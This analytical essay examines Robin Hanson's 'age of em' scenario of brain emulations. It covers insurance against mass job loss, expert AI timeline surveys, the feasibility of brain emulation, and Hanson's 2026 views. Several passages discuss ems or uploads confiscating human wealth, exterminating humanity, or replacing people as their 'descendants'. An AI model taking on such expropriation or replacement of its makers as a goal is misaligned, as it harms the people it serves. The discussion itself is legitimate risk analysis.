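Caplan chose the 0.5 per cent for illustration, and nobody knows the real rate, but a rate of upheaval that seems low to an em could be high in human time. Hanson didn't dispute the arithmetic, but said he had offered "a reasonable hope" and few guarantees. In October 2016 they debated at the Soho Forum, a New York debating series, and Caplan (2016) reported that Hanson saw a 30 per cent chance of ems exterminating mankind within a year of their creation. Hanson commented that he had meant to say at most 30 per cent, and wasn't sure what he had said.

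In an online discussion of the 2012 talk, one participant calculated that $20,000 would grow to about $81 million in a year of monthly doublings, and asked who would honour such a claim after what ems might experience as 5,000 years. Another cited Benjamin Franklin's bequest of 1790, which did pay out after two centuries of interest. Sceptics replied that Islamic charitable endowments once made up a large part of several economies, but most eventually disappeared, and that holders of Russian insurance policies in 1917 faced the risk of losing their money much sooner. Hanson said that he wasn't guaranteeing any particular investment, and that any future with faster change would bring such losses sooner.

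Two arguments in that discussion suggested that humans would keep their property. One was that rich ems, and ems who manage investment funds, would oppose confiscation because they would hold long-term claims of their own. The other was that humans might own so little of the total wealth, perhaps one part in a million billion, that no politician could promise ems a noticeable gain from taking it.

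The argument that humans' share of wealth would be too small to be worth stealing is hard to reconcile with Hanson's starting point, in which humans own all the capital. Robbing them would be very profitable while their share was large, and it would become too small to bother with only after they had lost nearly all of it. Until then, they would have to rely on their ownership for protection. Caplan compares them to the majority shareholders of General Motors, who control the company without assembling cars. But shareholders can count on courts and police, and in the em world ems would do those jobs.

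### Insurance for people who own little

Investments wouldn't help people who don't own any. Hanson said in 2017 that anyone without enough "insurance or sharing arrangements" before the transition would run out of money and starve, and he expected some places to prepare and others not to. He didn't explain how the insurance would work. Foresight Institute (2026) describes his talk that February, which lasted less than twelve minutes, as covering work, relationships and social structure, but doesn't mention insurance.

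Hanson describes the design in a blog post. It starts with a precisely defined event, such as labour-force participation falling from above 35 per cent to below 10 per cent in under ten years, by a set date. An owner of diversified assets, such as a global index fund, then splits each share into two certificates. One becomes the share if the event happens and the other becomes the share if it doesn't, so together they are worth one share. Workers buy the first kind, and investors buy the second.

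If a share costs $100 and traders put the chance of the event at 5 per cent, a worker might pay around $5 for a claim to the whole share if the event happens. The payout doesn't depend on an insurer staying solvent, because the share already exists. As the date approaches, workers move to certificates with later dates, and the prices give everyone a running estimate of the chance of mass job loss. Workers can also sell early if the event starts to look likely. They might need to, because in Hanson's example the certificates would pay nothing if labour force participation fell from 60 to 15 per cent.

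Hanson estimates that insuring a $30,000 job against a 1 per cent annual risk would cost about $300 a year. At fair odds, that premium buys a single payment of $30,000, or one year's wage. In the age of em, with the economy doubling every month, this would be plenty, because the money would double before the worker had spent much of it. If machines took the jobs without such growth, replacing the wage permanently would take $750,000 at a 4 per cent return, and the annual premium would be $7,500.

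The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected that insured workers would still suffer if mass unemployment changed society for the worse. Hanson answered that the more people were insured, the less society would suffer. People would have to buy the certificates, though, and Hanson admits that he has not yet persuaded anyone to pursue the idea. He suggests that technology firms could buy them for employees, and cities for residents. In *Resilient by Design* (2025), the economist Ioana Marinescu favours an income guarantee over insurance if joblessness becomes widespread and lasting. Unlike ordinary unemployment insurance, Hanson's certificates would provide lasting capital, but an income guarantee would also cover people who never bought certificates.

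### Deciding beforehand

Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, doubts that investments would protect anybody. In Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, he argues that very clever uploads would find a way to take all of humanity's income, leaving people only whatever welfare the uploads chose to give. He also argues that if uploads were not conscious, replacing humans with them would destroy what makes life worth living, and that a few large bombs could wipe out a population living in a handful of cities.

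Baum wants society to decide, before the technology exists, whether to allow uploading. Hanson's way of stopping it is to inspect everybody's computers. Baum instead considers research in neuroscience and brain imaging, which governments could slow long before anyone had an em to run. He concedes that the same research helps medicine and landmine detection, and that its near-term benefits probably outweigh the risk.

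Countries would still have to act together. Hanson warned the Mormon audience that some regions might try to prevent ems while others went ahead, and that ems who succeeded despite that opposition might resent humans. If he is right, a ban in only part of the world could make those ems less willing to let humans keep their savings.

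## Objections to the premises: timing, rival forms of AI and prediction itself

Bans, taxes and insurance matter only if ems arrive before some other kind of AI has taken most of the jobs. Hanson has guessed that ems are roughly a century away, but he writes in his blog post *Researcher Returns Diminish* that the guess "isn't central". His scenario needs ems to come before human-level AI built by the usual methods, even if both take many centuries.

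### Whether other AI will come first

In the 2017 lecture, Hanson supported this order by estimating how long human-level AI would take. He had asked people who had worked on AI for at least 20 years how much of the distance to human-level ability the field had covered in that time. They typically said 5 to 10 per cent, with no noticeable acceleration. At that rate, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years, hence his "2 to 4 centuries".

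The figure started as Hanson's own guess. In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson (2012) describes looking back over two decades of AI while at a conference on probability methods. The most impressive demonstration he saw there was a program that wrote sentences about short videos. Judges found 26.7 per cent of the sentences true and 7.9 per cent relevant to the main event. He put progress over that period at 5 to 10 per cent, at least in the areas he knew, and a few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed. Over the next five years he asked people he met at workshops and talks for the same estimate. The table gives ten of their answers and how long each field would still need if progress continued at the same rate.

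| Year | Researcher and field | Distance covered in 20 years | Change of pace | Years left on a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell, analogical reasoning | 5% | None | 380 |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan, knowledge representation | 10% | None | 180 |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie, natural language | 20% | Not given | 80 |
| 2013 | Boi Faltings, constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | Not given | 0 |
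| 2014 | Aaron Dollar, robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster | Over 1,980 |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi, constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower | 180 |
| 2015 | David Kelley, big data analysis | 5% | Faster in last 2–3 years | 380 |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz, language | 10% | Faster in last 5 years | 180 |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault, robotics | 5% | Faster in last 5 years | 380 |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt, explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | Not given | Over 3,980 |

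This is a small sample of people Hanson happened to meet, and their answers vary enormously. A typical answer of 5 to 10 per cent therefore doesn't establish when machines can do everything. That would depend on the slowest field needed for a complete worker, and nobody knows which field that is.

Hanson's assumption that progress will continue at a constant pace is a bigger weakness. In the summary of AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014), still only one researcher is listed as noticing acceleration, but the updated table marks four. Three of those four answered in 2015 and 2016, so Hanson's "no noticeable acceleration" was already out of date when he repeated it in 2017. If a field covered 5 per cent of the distance in its first 20 years and its pace doubled every 20 years, it would need another 68 years, compared with 380 at a constant pace.

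The percentages are also hard to interpret because the total distance to human-level ability is unclear. *The AI Progress Paradox* points out that each success in AI enlarges people's idea of what human-level ability involves, so the goal moves further away as researchers make progress. Hanson asked people to judge their field as they had conceived it 20 years earlier. That stops them from redefining the field around its successes, but they still have to guess the total distance.

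Researchers give much earlier dates when asked directly for a date. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) covered 2,778 of them, and PYMNTS reported the result under the headline *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*. In a September 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson had explained why he distrusts such answers. He said that researchers put the loss of most jobs about twice as far off as the point when computers can do nearly everything, though the two should come close together. In his view, people are overconfident about distant, abstract questions, while someone who has spent 20 years on the same hard problems knows what remains unsolved.

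He also argued that innovation comes mostly in small pieces, so human-level AI is unlikely to appear without warning. Even AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, seemed to him no bigger a jump than earlier ones in computing. But he said past progress is a guide only while researchers have similar problems, tools and incentives, and "if the regime would change, then past experience is not relevant."

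The regime does seem to have changed. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, product design and video animation. The best agent's work was at least as good as a human professional's on 2.5 per cent of the projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

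These scores don't measure distance to human level. A score can jump when agents reach the standard clients expect, even if their ability has been improving steadily, and the projects leave out physical work and jobs that depend on years with one employer. Still, Hanson's straight line allows for at most about half a percentage point of progress in 13 months, and it is hard to see how progress that slow could move the score by 39 points. He had also told AI Impacts that he would like somebody to track the automation of jobs as a measure of AI progress, and paid projects are much closer to that than a game of Go is.

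The index makes it less likely that ems come first, but it doesn't make them less feasible, because it contains no information about brain scans or cell models. If conventional AI took most jobs before anybody could run an em, wages might still fall and the economy might still grow very fast, because Hanson expects both from any machine that replaces workers. But his predictions about clans, short-term copies and a religious revival depend on workers who were once human. In 2017 he accepted that a cheaper and more effective kind of AI could end the em era, and the same AI could prevent that era from starting if it arrived earlier.

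Even if Hanson is right about the order, his estimate is a problem for the scenario. He told the Mormon audience that ems would go on writing software and might slowly automate all their own jobs. At his typical speed of 1,000 times human, ems would get through 400 subjective years of research in under five months, well within the year or two he allows for their era. He does say that ems could be slowed down because computers wouldn't speed up along with them. Programs that run one step at a time would seem slower to a faster programmer, who would do more of the work in her own head.

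### Emulating a brain that nobody can explain

In the 2016 interview for Scientific American, John Horgan asked Hanson why engineers should be able to emulate brains when scientists can't explain them. Hanson replied that explanation comes in degrees. Scientists partly understand muscle, bone, blood and skin, and they know a great deal about the eyes, ears and hands that exchange signals with the brain. Engineers have already built working replacements for many of these parts. He argued that an em would likewise replace the brain's signal processing, and that accurate cell models would be enough to build one.

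This answers the question as Horgan put it, but the emulation then depends entirely on the cell models. The makers of an artificial ear know what signals an ear should send to the brain, and can correct the device until it sends them. For most of the brain, nobody knows what the right output would be, so small errors in the cell models could go unnoticed until the whole emulation behaved strangely. A scan also has to capture whatever makes one cell differ from another of the same type, including the changes that store memories. Hanson told the Mormon audience that emulations looked roughly a century away even if the models have to reproduce the brain's structure in very fine detail.

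The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) gives an idea of the scale of the task. In 175 pages, with 41 expert contributors, it covers recording brain activity, mapping connections and computer modelling in five species, ranging from a worm with about 300 neurons to humans with 86 billion. Biologists published the worm's wiring diagram in 1986, yet researchers are still studying it.

Mapping has reached much larger pieces of tissue. In *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, the MICrONS Consortium (2025) reconstructed about a cubic millimetre of a mouse's brain, with more than 200,000 cells and half a billion connections. The team had first recorded the activity of about 75,000 of the neurons while the mouse watched videos. Cell models need recordings like these because a wiring map doesn't fully show how each cell responds to its inputs.

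A human brain is more than a million times larger than that sample, a gap of about 20 doublings. Closing it would take 40 years if scanning capacity doubled every two years, and a century if it doubled every five. Hanson's date is therefore not absurd as far as scanning is concerned, but this arithmetic leaves out the cell models. AI that can do research might speed up both, but that AI would then have arrived before emulations.

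Some people now discuss whether emulation could help as powerful AI arrives, perhaps by providing AI with safer goals. *Will Whole Brain Emulation Matter for the AI Transition*, a 2026 memo, examines that hope. A reader who agreed with the memo concluded that emulation is unlikely to reduce the risk from AI and is a bad investment.

### A pattern made of two jumps

Hanson bases his monthly doubling time on two past jumps in economic growth. His 2017 charts also included older periods, when animal brains and, before them, genomes grew even more slowly. These periods add more jumps, but they involve growth in the size of brains and genomes rather than economies.

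The forecast is also sensitive to how fast today's economy grows. Hanson said in 2017 that it doubles every 15 years, but in a 2026 podcast interview, Info-Tech's *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, he said every 20. The 20-year figure means that industry grew 50 times faster than farming, rather than 67 times. A third jump of similar size would then give a doubling time of 4 to 21 weeks, rather than 3 to 12.

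His claim that past eras lasted for similar numbers of doublings is only roughly true at best. Farming lasted from about 5000 BC to about 1750, or seven doublings at one every thousand years. Industry has had up to 18 since then at his 2017 rate, and the industrial era hasn't ended. A forecast based on the farming figure would have put its end in the 1850s. If the age of em lasted for only seven monthly doublings, the economy would grow 128-fold, rather than the million-fold that 20 doublings would bring.

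*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* questions the whole approach with the example of somebody using past economic transitions to forecast the years after a 100-megaton bomb. Looking at similar past cases helps to correct a known bias, such as underestimating how long a project will take, but according to the post it probably can't rule out an event of a new kind. This is a fair criticism of using the growth chart alone. Hanson's other argument, that factories could make workers as fast as they make machines, doesn't depend on the chart, though it doesn't give a precise doubling time either.

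At the 2012 Singularity Summit, a listener asked whether such fast growth might "rip the whole thing apart", through lost resources or power or something unforeseen. Hanson answered that farmers, whose economy doubled every thousand years, might have thought nobody could cope with a doubling every 15 years. In his view, how fast people can handle change limits how fast the economy can grow. He added that societies have learned to hide much of their growth, which is why the world of 15 years earlier doesn't feel only half as good as the present. He would predict slower growth if ems couldn't adapt to monthly doublings.

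The fast growth rate therefore depends on ems being able to adapt. They would have an advantage here, since a month would feel like 83 years to a typical em. But growth doesn't always slow down when it reaches a limit. Banks can lend too much for years before a crash, and em cities could similarly outgrow their power supplies or defences before anybody noticed. The listener was asking about a society that doesn't slow down in time, which Hanson's reply doesn't cover.

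In the Info-Tech interview he added that fast-growing parts of an economy sometimes leave slow ones behind. Industry kept growing even though subsistence farmers didn't catch up, because it could get food in other ways. So he said people should worry less that the world will change faster than it can handle, and more that they won't be able to keep up themselves.

### Merged minds

At the Summit, Hanson placed the merging of minds in a later era and said only that humans already coordinate far more than most species and that ems would too. He answered more fully in 2017, when a questioner asked what would happen if ems could combine. Hanson believes that minds, like old software, become harder to adapt as they accumulate experience, so he expects an em's career to last about a century. Merging two copies would add their wear together, so if each had worked for ten years since they split,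 the merged em would have aged by 20. Working ems would therefore avoid merging, and would also avoid remembering tasks that they could do just as well and then forget. Retired ems have less to lose, so thousands of slow ones might merge.

This is a guess about a process nobody has observed, and a method that kept only the useful lessons from each copy might avoid most of the wear. The black-box assumption also has to hold for longer than it seems, because a year or two of calendar time is one or two thousand years for ems at typical speed. Some ems would surely be neuroscientists, with complete working brains to experiment on and a strong commercial reason to learn to edit them, so Hanson's later era might begin within months of calendar time.

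### What a 1 per cent chance is worth

Hanson told the Mormon audience that about 20 per cent of the books on Amazon have the keyword "history" and 1 per cent have "future". Intellectuals explain this by saying that the past, unlike the future, leaves documents and buildings to study. Hanson answers that we can study the future with theory.

In the Info-Tech interview, Hanson said that he crammed his book with detail to prove how much was possible, and that he thinks he succeeded. The book does prove that standard theories can be used to draw conclusions about ems. We can't yet tell whether those conclusions are right, because nobody can check a claim about em cities the way historians can check a theory against a newly found document.

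Hanson doesn't claim that the em scenario is probable. He told Horgan that if the future deserves a hundred books on different scenarios, any scenario with at least a 1 per cent chance deserves one, and that ems meet this standard. He repeated the argument to Info-Tech in 2026. He would also like betting markets to estimate how likely each technology is.

In October 2016, however, the host of the Singularity Weblog podcast said in introducing an interview with Hanson that he hoped the scenario was as unlikely as Hanson had estimated, "i.e. 1 in 1,000". By Hanson's own rule, a scenario that unlikely would not merit a book. The host was paraphrasing Hanson and may have got the figure wrong.

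Both numbers can also be right if one is the chance that ems are the first human-level AI and the other is the chance that their world closely matches the book. Twenty independent predictions that are each 70 per cent likely have only about a 1 in 1,250 chance of all coming true. A reader can therefore take the general scenario seriously and still expect many of the details to be wrong.

### Hanson's view in 2026

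Hanson told Info-Tech that he now fears, and perhaps even expects, that the em future will come later than he had hoped. He attributes the delay to what he calls cultural drift, and it has little to do with language models. He still sees a "substantial chance" that ems will be the first human-level AI.

Hanson argues that cultures, like species, stay well adapted when there are many of them, when the badly adapted ones die out, and when neither the cultures nor their surroundings change too fast. Three centuries ago there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, all conservative and exposed to famine and war. Now there are a few large, rich and safe cultures whose members admire people who change the culture, and the world economy doubles every 20 years instead of every thousand. He sees falling fertility as the clearest sign that these cultures are becoming badly adapted. He expects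 population to peak and then fall, and innovation to slow as population falls. Insular groups that keep having children, such as the Amish, might then replace today's civilisation, and the cycle might repeat several times before ems appear.

The topics listed for an undated interview with Hanson in The Cognitive Revolution's *From Poetry to Programming* also include "A several century innovation pause", next to a heading about reaching full human-level AI in the next 60 to 90 years. If those headings reflect his view, human-level AI will either arrive within a few generations or be delayed for a long time.

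A shrinking population would slow innovation much less if AI did the research. Hanson accepts that advanced AI could solve the population problem, since AIs could multiply as fast as the market would pay for them, but he doubts that today's systems will get that far. He says bursts of excitement about AI have come roughly every 30 years for over a century, and he bets that this one isn't the last. He expects spending on software to triple, with about a fifth of it going to AI companies and providing half of their revenue. The effect would be about as large as the internet's or somewhat larger, enough to keep the economy doubling every 20 years but not to speed it up. Most other people's jobs would be safe for now.

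The Remote Labor Index is evidence against the narrow part of this forecast, because it covers work outside software, such as architecture and video animation. It is weaker evidence against his view of growth, because companies can take years to reorganise around a tool that already works.

Hanson also thinks language models judge writers more by their arguments and less by their prestige than people do. He is hopeful that they could find and resolve contradictions between academic fields whose researchers rarely talk to each other. When he points out such a conflict to a model, it acknowledges it and proposes a solution, but the next person to ask gets the old answer.

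If AI replaces people, Hanson wants people to regard it as their descendant. He says that in Darwin's theory, a descendant is anything that comes later and shares your features because you caused it to. He accuses people who worry about AI of treating it like an alien fleet on its way to Earth. He argues that evolution made humans suspicious of rivals who live alongside them but indulgent towards descendants, even strange ones. AIs can't be rivals yet because capable ones don't exist.

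But once AIs existed, they would live alongside the people who made them and might want the same land, energy and money. Children usually inherit after their parents die, but AIs could be descendants who compete with their makers. The same is true of ems, although an em would at least remember having been human.
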